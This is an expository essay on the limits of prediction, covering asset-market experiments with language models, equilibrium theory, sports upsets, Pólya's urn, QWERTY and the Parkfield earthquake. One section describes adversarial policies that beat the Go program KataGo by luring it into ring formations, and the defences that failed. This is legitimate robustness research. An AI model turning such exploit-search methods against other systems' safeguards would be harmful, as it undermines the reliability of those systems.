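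Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put 15 language models into another asset market that had produced bubbles with people. In each of 50 periods, six traders forecast the next price and earned more for smaller errors. Their forecasts then set the current price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The asset's value is 60, because if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1, so their forecasts are nearly right. The formula closes only about 5% of the gap between the forecast and the asset's value, so traders who expect prices to keep rising can easily outweigh this correction.

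Some models kept the price near 60, while others produced bubbles. When the researchers mixed different models in one market, the same set-up sometimes stayed stable and sometimes produced repeated bubbles. Some advanced models that kept prices stable among copies of themselves started following trends when other models did. The rules were fixed and unbreakable, but they let errors reinforce themselves. A forecaster who knew the rules perfectly would still have needed to know about the traders, and even then could not always have predicted the outcome.

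### Economies with many markets

Each of Smith's 1962 markets had only one good, and the cards fixed its value to each trader. In a whole economy, a higher price for bread makes bakers richer and changes what everyone spends on other things. Léon Walras, who founded the theory of economy-wide equilibrium in the nineteenth century, imagined an announcer who calls out prices, raises them for goods in short supply, lowers them for goods in surplus, and allows no trade until supply equals demand in every market.

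In 1960, Herbert Scarf showed that the announcer might never finish. In a version of Scarf's example, one person owns the apples and wants equal amounts of apples and bread. Another owns the bread and wants equal amounts of bread and cheese. A third owns the cheese and wants equal amounts of cheese and apples. If each starts with the same quantity, all three markets balance when the prices are equal. But at any other prices:

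- Apples are in short supply when cheese costs more than bread.
- Bread is in short supply when apples cost more than cheese.
- Cheese is in short supply when bread costs more than apples.

Each price change creates the conditions for the next, so the prices go round and round the equilibrium without getting any closer.

In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that such problems are not limited to a few odd examples. Even if every consumer chooses perfectly rationally, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way. An economy can therefore have several equilibria, like the pendulum with its three magnets, and prices can move away from an equilibrium. To rule this out, economists have to assume more about what people want and own.

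A less specific prediction may still hold. Sunder reports that random traders exchanging several goods almost always reach a point where nobody can gain from further trade without someone else losing. But there are usually many such points, and who ends up rich can differ greatly from one to another.

### Players who can change the rules

Chess has fixed rules too, but who wins still depends on skill. In Smith's auction, every deal that both sides profit from adds to the total gain, so even selfish or careless traders tend to increase it. The rules don't determine how traders share the gain. If Ann is a better bargainer than Ed, she may buy from him for $3 instead of $5.50, but the total will be the same. So we can forecast the total without knowing how skilful the traders are, but not who will gain the most.

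Even the forecast of the total gain holds only if traders keep their contracts and can't steal the goods or threaten one another. Smith also required that they not collude. Suppose all four sellers in the small market secretly agree not to accept less than $8. Ann and Ben still buy, from Ed and Fay, and the total gain falls only from $13 to $12. But the sellers' combined profit rises from $5.50 (at an equilibrium price of $5.50) to $10, and the buyers' falls from $7.50 to $2.

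Small changes to the trading rules can also matter. Smith's eighth market, in which only sellers could name prices, was the clearest failure to converge among the ten. Five buyers overpaid in the first period, saw the price fall, and refused high offers from then on. The average price stayed below the forecast of $2.25 for the next three periods, ending at $2.12. When Smith let buyers name prices again, the average rose to $2.23 and then $2.29. This market involved only one group of students.

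Only the experimenter can make such a change in an experiment, but the people who run a real market can change its rules while others are trading. In January 1980, after the Hunt brothers and their partners had bought an enormous amount of silver, New York's Commodity Exchange allowed only trades that closed existing positions. Silver had just reached about $50 an ounce, and by late March it was below $11.

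## How often the weaker side wins in sport and in Go

A forecaster could predict the total gain in one of Smith's auctions without knowing how skilled the traders were. To predict the winner of a contest, a forecaster has to know which side is stronger, by how much, and how many decisive events (points, goals, battles) the contest contains.

At deuce in tennis, the score is level and the first player to get two points ahead wins the game. A player with a 55% chance of winning each point will win from there about 60% of the time. If the rules required a lead of 20 points instead, the same player would win 98% of the time. In general, if the stronger side wins each event with chance p and needs a lead of n, its chance of winning the contest is

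pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ).

In each sequence of events where the stronger side wins the contest after losing k events, it must have won n + k, so the sequence has probability pⁿ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ᵏ. Swapping the winner of every event gives a sequence where the weaker side wins the contest, which has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ⁿ times as likely as the second, whatever k is, so the odds on the stronger side are also (p/(1 − p))ⁿ.

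| Chance of winning each event | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 10 | Lead of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 99.97% |

A small edge can therefore make the result nearly certain, but only in a long contest. When p is 55%, a contest lasts 193 events on average before one side leads by 20.

### When more events don't help

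The formula assumes that the events are independent, that p stays the same, that the contest can't end early, and that the forecaster knows p. Here is what can happen to the 98% when one of those assumptions fails:

| Contest won by a lead of 20 | Chance that the predicted side wins |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold, and p is 55% | 98% |
| Events come in runs of ten with the same winner | 60% |
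| The stronger side's edge shrinks by 1% after each event | At most 75% |
| Each event has a 1% chance of ending the contest at random | 61% |
| The forecaster is only 80% sure which side is stronger | 79% |

If events come in runs of ten and the same side wins every event in a run, a lead of 20 events is a lead of only two runs. The contest is then no more predictable than a tennis game at deuce, where a player must lead by two points to win.

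The edge might also shrink because the weaker side learns. With p at 55%, the stronger side's lead at first grows by 0.1 per event on average. If that growth shrinks by 1% with each event, the average lead can't exceed 10, however long the contest lasts. A side that wins by 20 three times out of four and loses by 20 otherwise has an average final lead of 10, so the stronger side can win such a contest at most three times out of four.

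In the next row, an accident such as an injury can end the contest at any point and is equally likely to favour either side. About three quarters of these contests end by accident before either side is 20 ahead.

Doubt about which side is stronger limits how accurate a forecast can be, however many events the contest has. If there is a 20% chance that the forecaster picked the weaker side, a longer contest only makes it more certain that a wrong pick will lose. Watching some of the events first would help, because the forecaster could then change the pick.

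### Upsets in five leagues

In *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner counted upsets in more than 300,000 games from five sports leagues. They worked out the standings for each day of every season and called a game an upset if the team with the worse record that day won. They counted a tie as half an upset and left out games between teams with equal records.

*How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) studied four of the same leagues using betting odds from 2006 to 2016. The chances of winning implied by the odds closely matched the actual results. The researchers used these chances to estimate each team's strength from week to week, and then how often the better of two randomly chosen teams would win on neutral ground.

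| League | Games per team in a season | Upset rate | Better team's typical chance, from betting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English top-division football | 40 | 45.2% | Not studied |
| Major League Baseball | 156 | 44.1% | 56% |
| National Hockey League | 71 | 41.4% | 57% |
| National Basketball Association (NBA) | 79 | 36.5% | 67% |
| National Football League (NFL) | 14 | 36.4% | 64% |

The two methods agree to within about four percentage points, although one uses only past results and the other only odds. A team with a worse record is not always the weaker team, especially early in a season. But when Ben-Naim and colleagues ignored the first half of every season, the upset rates changed by less than 0.7 percentage points on average.

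They also built a model in which the team with the worse record always has the same chance q of winning. If the season went on forever, teams' winning percentages would spread out evenly between q and 1 − q, with a standard deviation of

σ = (1/2 − q)/√3.

Real seasons are much shorter, so the researchers simulated seasons of realistic length and adjusted q until the spread of winning percentages looked like the real one. This gave a q of 46% for English football, close to the measured rate, but 31% for the NFL, which is too low. The model ignores home advantage and gives the underdog the same chance in a mismatch as in a close game.

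All the teams in this model start out equal. Some win their first few games by luck, which makes them favourites in later games. The model still produces fairly realistic standings, so we can't tell from a league table alone whether the top team was better to begin with.

These upset rates would also be a poor guide to a contest between very unequal sides, because leagues select teams of roughly similar strength, and American leagues let weak teams choose first among new players. The 44% rate in baseball doesn't mean a school team would have much chance against professionals.

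### Low scores, short seasons and knockouts

Football has many upsets partly because it has few goals. Teams at the World Cup scored an average of 1.43 goals each per match between 1938 and 2006. Suppose goals come at random at a steady rate, and one team scores 60% of them on average. At the World Cup's average scoring rate, the better team wins 51% of the time, draws 24% and loses 25%. At ten times that rate, it would win about 84% of the time and lose about 12%.

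*Are soccer matches badly designed experiments?* (Skinner and Freeman, 2009) uses the final score to estimate the chance that the weaker team on the day won. With no prior knowledge about the teams, its method gives a 25% chance after a 1–0 win, 31% after 2–1 and 6% after 3–0. Only 5 of the 64 matches at the 2006 World Cup had scores that gave at least 90% confidence that the better team had won. The real chances of the weaker team winning are higher than these estimates, because teams that meet at this level are usually close in ability.

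Goals may not be independent either. Matches with very high scores are more common than a steady scoring rate would predict. Skinner and Freeman mention one explanation, "football fever", in which goals encourage more goals. If so, a 4–0 win is weaker evidence of a skill gap than four independent goals would be. But combining results from teams with different scoring rates would also produce more high scores, so the totals alone don't show which explanation is right.

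Luck has a larger effect on the results of short seasons, just as it does in low-scoring games. If every game were a coin toss, the standard deviation of teams' winning percentages would be about 13 points over 14 games, but only 4 points over 156. In the NFL the actual figure is 21 points, so luck could account for much of the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

A baseball team with a 56% chance of winning each game wins a best-of-seven series about 63% of the time, while a basketball team with a 67% chance wins one about 83% of the time. Lopez and colleagues calculated that baseball would need series of about 75 games to make its playoffs as predictable as the NBA's. A team with a 56% chance in every game would win a series that long about 85% of the time.

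Knockout tournaments are hard to predict because one loss eliminates a team. In the 2007 season, the New England Patriots won all 16 regular-season games and then lost the Super Bowl. Skinner and Freeman estimate that the best team at a football World Cup has only about a 28% chance of winning it even after reaching the last 16, because it has to avoid an upset in four matches in a row.

*Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) compares knockout tournaments with leagues. If the underdog has a 25% chance in every game, the best of 16 teams wins a knockout 32% of the time, and the weakest wins once in 256 tournaments on average. A very weak team is far less likely to win a league, but several of the top teams usually still have a realistic chance after all the teams have played each other. To make sure that the best team wins, the total number of games has to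 grow with the cube of the number of teams, so twice as many teams need eight times as many games.

Luck can also produce circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Skinner and Freeman looked at 147 groups of three World Cup teams that had all played one another without a draw, and found circles in 17 of them, or 12%. Purely random results would give 25%. Skinner and Freeman expected about 16% from unlucky results alone, so luck can explain the circles without C having a special way of beating A. In Go, however, researchers have deliberately created a circle that has little to do with luck.

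### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo is a free Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network's evaluation of the board with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move, and at 4,096 visits it is already far stronger than the best human players.

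Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program purely to beat KataGo. Their first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search, but a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against a version of KataGo with that rule. These are its results against KataGo without the rule:

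| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often lowers this estimate only one move before it loses the whole ring.

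The attacker is otherwise bad at Go and loses to amateurs, who have almost no chance against KataGo. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, so the researchers did not simply build a stronger player.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

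### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which the researchers trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to beat it. The third was a new Go program built around a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, in case KataGo's older type of network caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defence. The table also includes a figure for the December 2023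 version at 65,536 visits, taken from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

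The defences faced different attackers, so the table doesn't rank them. All of these wins came from rings of stones. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick that gets it to give away two stones for no good reason.

The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that, over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. But KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen and still failed against slightly different ones. A novice can easily defend against all of them once someone has explained the trick.

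Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, discussed the weakness in a livestream in August 2026. He said that people could now beat top Go programs by "playing dumb", as 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke said that this exploited a bug and didn't reflect real strength, and that knowing about it in 2017 would have been enough to beat AlphaGo. His claim about AlphaGo is a guess, but the ring attack has worked on at least five other strong Go programs.

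According to KataGo's website, its first official release with transformer networks came out in July 2026, and it began using them to generate training games in late August. These networks are stronger than the earlier ones, but the 2024 experiment gives no reason to expect that switching to a transformer will by itself remove the blind spot.

### A win with a head start

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one without relying on the ring trick. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns.

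After losing the first game badly, Shin chose an opening in the second that settled a large part of the board early. This left KataGo less room to catch up, and Shin won by four and a half points. He won the final game by eleven and a half points, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026).

Shin's strategy makes sense for a weaker side that starts ahead. Such a side wants as few decisive events as possible, because each one gives the stronger side another chance to use its skill. Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by ordinary play, but Pelrine, a much weaker player who knew the trick, could beat it even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

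### When a weaker side can search for a weakness

KataGo's strength predicts its results very well against people who play normally, but it did not predict its results against the attacker, because p depends on both opponents. Chess ratings, which estimate players' chances against one another from past games, have the same limitation when an opponent has spent months looking for one weakness.

Finding such a weakness is difficult even when it is easy to exploit afterwards. People had been playing against KataGo and using it to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these blind spots before them. Training the ring attacker took the equivalent of one powerful graphics processor running for about six years.

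The researchers also had unusually good conditions for practice. They could run KataGo's network on any position as often as they liked, and the network stayed the same while they looked for ways to beat it. Losing a game used up only computing time. They could start the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo and move on to stronger ones as it improved. If the attacker had faced only the strongest version, it would have lost almost every game at first and had little to learn from.

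A weaker side that can't get a copy of its opponent may be able to practise on something similar. Without further training, the ring attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but an ordinary player as weak as the attacker would have had practically no chance. People who understood the idea behind the attack adapted it and beat both programs.

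Preparing like this for a war is much harder. A general can study an enemy's past campaigns and hold exercises against officers who imitate its methods, but can't fight the enemy a thousand times to learn what works. The enemy may also change its plans in the meantime. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence for Go programs, which is to keep updating them while attackers are still looking for a way to win.

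The stronger side must also have a weakness to find. A perfect player of noughts and crosses never loses, however long the opponent prepares. Go is too complicated for anyone to play perfectly, so every Go program must have weaknesses, although they could be too hard to find or exploit. Some training methods are designed to produce play that no opponent can exploit, and programs trained this way have beaten professional poker players.

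The stronger side can also search for weaknesses, and often has more resources to do so. If it can practise against a copy or a good model of its opponent, its advantage may be larger than its ordinary results suggest.

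## Song charts and technical standards that depend on early luck

More people notice and try a song when it is near the top of a chart, which helps it stay there or climb higher. Economists call this kind of process, in which being ahead makes getting further ahead more likely, increasing returns. Increasing returns can produce path dependence, so an accidental early lead may decide which songs become hits. Measuring how much early luck contributed to a hit would require releasing the same songs to the same public several times.

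### Eight charts for the same songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website with 48 songs by bands that almost nobody knew and recruited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it for free.

A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight groups, whose members could also see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 1,400 people choosing alone and about 700 in each group. The songs appeared in random order the first time, but the second time people in the eight groups saw them ranked by downloads.

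In both experiments, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in each of the eight groups than among people choosing alone. A song's share of downloads also varied more between groups than between random halves of the people choosing alone. The researchers needed that second comparison because each group downloaded the average song only about 20 times, so chance alone would have produced some differences between groups.

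Both effects were larger when the site ranked the songs, which suggests that a stronger signal makes success less predictable. However, the two experiments also drew different audiences. For example, 36% of participants were female in the first and 74% in the second.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people choosing alone. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality but came first in one group and 40th in another. A song among the five best in quality had only about a 50% chance of finishing in a group's top five.

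Quality probably kept some influence because people could hear a song before downloading it. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012) and found that the download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. In a 2008 follow-up to the original experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs the false popularity partly became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

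*Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) mentions an experiment of this kind, supervised in a computer laboratory, that found no evidence of social influence. It also reports a study in which the order of the list affected unpredictability more than the popularity figures did, so the people who run a chart may have some control over how predictable it is. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) models a site that lists songs by quality instead of downloads. In this model, the winner is predictable and social influence helps the best song. But the site has to find out which songs are best before their popularity distorts the evidence.

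### Pólya's urn

An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and keeps repeating this. The mathematician George Pólya used this process to model the spread of disease. It shows how one competitor can gain a large lead over another even when they start out equal.

If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blacks is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, any particular sequence of n draws that includes k reds has probability

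k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

whatever order the colours come in. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the chance of exactly k reds is 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n. After a hundred draws, 3 reds are as likely as 50. A hundred tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly include more than 30 heads, but a hundred draws from the urn have only a 69% chance of including more than 30 reds.

The share of red balls always approaches some limit, but at the start every limit between 0 and 1 is equally likely (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). The first few draws strongly influence the limit, a point *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) makes in comparing the urn to life.

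| Draws so far | Chance that red ends up with more than half |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One red | 75% |
| Two reds | 87.5% |
| Five reds | 98.4% |

All urns start the same way, as did all eight music charts, and their outcomes differ because of what happens next. With the pendulum over three magnets, by contrast, the starting point decides the end state. For this reason, the political scientist Scott Page distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

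Someone who watches only one urn can't tell that luck decided its final share. If that share is 70% red, the draws have the same statistics as independent tosses of a coin weighted from the start to come up red 70% of the time. To distinguish luck from a fixed advantage, an observer would need several urns, just as Salganik and colleagues needed several charts.

In a variation by Bernard Friedman, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Pemantle notes that the share of red then approaches exactly one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. But with those numbers, the total number of draws must grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁵⁰ to halve the expected gap between the share and one half. If each draw adds two balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the factor is only about 2.8. A forecaster therefore needs to know both that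 a correction exists and how strong it is.

### When one technology takes the whole market

Pólya's urn nearly always ends up with a mixture of colours, but with some technologies the benefit of joining the majority is so large that eventually everyone does. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur modelled this with people who choose, one after another, between two technologies, A and B.

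Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example in which people arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. With no earlier users, a person gets a payoff of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other. Every ten users add one point to a technology's payoff, so someone who prefers B will choose A once A has over 20 more users than B.

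Until then, the lead moves up and down at random, as if each arrival were a coin toss. On average, one technology gets 21 ahead after about 440 people have chosen. From then on, everybody chooses the leader, so its lead keeps growing.

A forecaster who knows all the payoffs can be almost certain that one technology will take over, but has only a 50% chance of naming the right one. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers will soon all keep to the same side of the road, but nobody can predict which side. Some real countries have settled on the left and others on the right.

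The winner is this unpredictable only if the technologies are closely matched. If more than half of the people prefer A, its chance of winning follows from the formula for a contest that ends when one side is a certain number of points ahead.

| Share of people who prefer A | Chance that A wins if a lead of 3 decides | Chance that A wins if a lead of 21 decides |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
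| 51% | 53% | 70% |
| 55% | 65% | 98.5% |
| 60% | 77% | 99.98% |

A lead of 3 would be enough if every user, rather than every ten, added a point to the payoff. The stronger the increasing returns, the sooner the market locks in to one technology and the more the result depends on who happens to arrive first. When returns are weaker, the more popular technology has more time to pull ahead.

Even the forecast that one technology will dominate can fail. Arthur notes that two technologies may share the market if the benefits of extra users level off. Returns can also diminish, as with hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the best dam sites run out. In the model, diminishing returns keep pushing the market back towards an even split, whatever order people arrive in.

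Different parts of a market can settle on different standards, as happened with railway gauges (the distance between the rails). The engineer George Stephenson used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from coal tramways near Newcastle, and most of the world's railways now have it. New lines usually copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, but some regions had already built large networks with other gauges. Puffert reports that Australia and Argentina still have three each. It was therefore fairly safe to predict that neighbouring lines would match, but wrong to extend that prediction to a single world gauge.

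### Can anyone steer the market?

People in Arthur's model consider only current payoffs. In another version, A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by one point for every ten users, while B's starts at 4 and rises by three. Everyone chooses A, although B would be better for everyone once it had more than 30 users.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of path dependence in economics, objected that a company owning B could sell it cheaply at first and raise the price later. If people can foresee the better result and coordinate their choices, an accidental lead doesn't have to last. Puffert accepts this but answers that people often can't foresee how a new technology will develop. For example, Stephenson's contemporaries didn't know that their local lines would one day belong to a continental network.

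The competition between video recorders supports parts of both arguments. Sony's Betamax reached the market first but lost to JVC's VHS. VHS tapes could record for longer, and JVC shared its system with several other manufacturers. Once VHS was ahead, suppliers and distributors backed it partly because they expected it to win.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to a typewriter that Christopher Sholes developed in Milwaukee between 1867 and 1873. Sholes rearranged the keys because the metal bars that carried the letters tended to jam. The gun maker Remington then manufactured the machine. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States, and rival machines without the jamming problem were appearing.

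In David's account, QWERTY then gained a decisive advantage from touch typing, which typists first learned on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the keyboard that most offices had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply but typists could not easily retrain, so the manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David compares this to a generalised Pólya's urn in which one colour is certain to take over but nobody can predict which.

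He also argues that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cites wartime US Navy experiments with the keyboard August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. The experiments supposedly showed that the extra speed would cover the cost of retraining a typist within ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. Their *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason, describes problems with the Navy study. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75% faster, compared with 28% for 18 typists who got more training on QWERTY. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost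 half. According to a later researcher, Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the study himself.

The large advantage claimed for Dvorak's keyboard therefore has little support. Puffert reports estimates of between 2% and 10%, which is probably too small to justify retraining. QWERTY also suited the machine it came from. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) describes a count of letter pairs in a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain. Typing the book with QWERTY would have made neighbouring typebars strike one after the other 146 times, compared with 2,358 times for Dvorak's layout on the same machine.

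Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY was no accident of history, which is convincing about its design but doesn't explain why the layout outlasted the jamming problem. David argues that it lasted because typists had already learned it, an explanation that doesn't require QWERTY to be a bad keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but Puffert points out that they give no evidence that manufacturers did so in the years that mattered.

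The cost of retraining typists is a good explanation for why QWERTY has lasted. Early typing lessons plausibly decided which keyboard won, though this is unproven. History ran only once, so nobody can check how often another keyboard would have won.

### Political opinions and invented conventions

Michael Macy and colleagues applied the separate-groups method to politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019). They asked about 4,600 American Democrats and Republicans for their views on unfamiliar issues, such as whether to use AI to catch online criminals. People in some groups answered without knowing what anyone else thought, while those in other groups could see which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far.

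When people could see how each party's members were answering, the parties often divided sharply over issues that had barely divided them otherwise. But the Democrats in one group could end up supporting what the Republicans supported in another, depending on what the first few people had said. A forecaster could have expected the parties to disagree without knowing which would take which side. The issues were new to most participants, so the result is much weaker evidence about long-standing disputes such as abortion.

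Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli ran a similar test with language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired up models from a population, typically 24 copies of the same model. Each model in a pair picked a name from a list, and both scored points if the names matched. Each model's memory held only its own recent rounds, but whole populations still settled on a single name.

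Which name won was also partly predictable. Over many runs, some names won much more often than others, even where individual models had shown no preference in their first choice. The bias came from how the models reacted to one another, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed it. Small groups that always used a different name could sometimes overturn the convention, though the size they needed varied greatly between models. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the experiment and may have different biases.

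### Recognising increasing returns in advance

A forecaster can look for increasing returns before anyone has a lead by asking how each success affects the next attempt. Telephones have increasing returns because each new one makes a telephone more useful to the next buyer, unlike dams, each of which uses up a good site. In a war or a contest with an AI, the forecaster would ask whether early gains provide resources that make later gains easier.

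The forecaster should also find out what people can see when they choose and how easily they can switch later. An early lead matters more when a ranking is visible or when it is hard to switch. It matters less when people can try products for free or when owners can afford to promote a product that has fallen behind. Free trials and promotion act like the thermostat's correction, although neither is guaranteed to cancel a lead completely.

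Where experiments are possible, a small push can show which kind of feedback is stronger. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes how Lev Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen comments on a website an extra positive or negative vote as soon as they appeared. The positive vote attracted more positive votes, and final ratings rose by about 25% on average. The negative vote attracted more negative votes but even more positive ones, so it had no significant effect overall. The website therefore had increasing returns for positive votes but corrected negative ones, and someone who tested only one kind of vote would have got the wrong idea about the other.

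Without an experiment, the best evidence comes from places that developed separately. If similar countries have each settled firmly on different standards, early events probably mattered. If they all chose the same one independently, it probably had an advantage. The forecaster has to check that the choices were independent, because railways in many countries have the same gauge partly because they copied Stephenson.

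Increasing returns can also make the more detailed outcome easier to predict once the process has started. Before the first draw from Pólya's urn, all final shares of red are equally likely. After a hundred draws, the final share will typically be within about five percentage points of the current one.

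## An earthquake and a fallen empire that were foreseen without their dates

The strain on an earthquake fault has a steadier cause than the mix of balls in an urn, which the first few draws can settle almost for good. Along the San Andreas fault in California, the Pacific plate slides past the North American plate at about 3.5 centimetres a year, and it keeps moving whether or not the last earthquake came when expected.

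Some stretches of the fault creep and produce only small shocks, while others stick for decades or centuries and then slip all at once. Near the town of Parkfield, a patch 20 to 25 kilometres long seems to have slipped in six similar earthquakes of about magnitude 6, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) used these dates to forecast that the next one would come before 1993.

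In Bakun and Lindh's model, each earthquake moves the two sides of the patch by about 60 centimetres, and the plates build up that much strain again at 2.8 centimetres a year. That takes 21.4 years, close to the average gap of 21.9 years between earthquakes. The model also assumes that the patch has a fixed maximum strength, so an earthquake can come early but never late. The 1934 earthquake had come about a decade early, and Bakun and Lindh suggested that a smaller shock nearby had triggered it. The next one came on schedule in 1966, two average gaps after 1922. They therefore left 1934 out when they fitted a line to the dates, which gave January 1988 for the next earthquake, give or take 5.2 years.

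A national panel of experts endorsed the forecast, and scientists installed instruments around the patch to record the earthquake. It finally came on 28 September 2004. In the Los Angeles Times' *Parkfield, Often Shaken, Is Really Stirred by 6.0 Quake*, "For me, this is like Christmas" is the reaction of a technician who had been visiting the instruments for 17 years.

### What the seismologists got right

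The California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN) went through the forecast point by point in CISN's *Comparison with the forecast*:

| What seismologists expected | What happened in 2004 |
|---|---|
| The same patch of fault slips | It did |
| Magnitude of about 6 | Magnitude 6.0 |
| Before 1993 | More than 11 years later |
| The slip starts in the northwest and runs southeast, as in 1934 and 1966 | It started in the southeast and ran northwest |
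| A magnitude 5 foreshock, which came 17 minutes ahead in 1934 and 1966 | No foreshock |

The forecast got the place and size right, but it is unclear how much of that success was due to the model. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* (Jackson and Kagan, 2006) calls the forecast unsuccessful and argues that an earthquake of this general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance. If magnitude 6 earthquakes struck Parkfield once every 22 years on average, regardless of when the last one was, the chance of at least one would be about 30% between 1985 and 1993, and 59% between 1985 and September 2004. So an earthquake by 2004 is weak evidence that the fault runs on a cycle.

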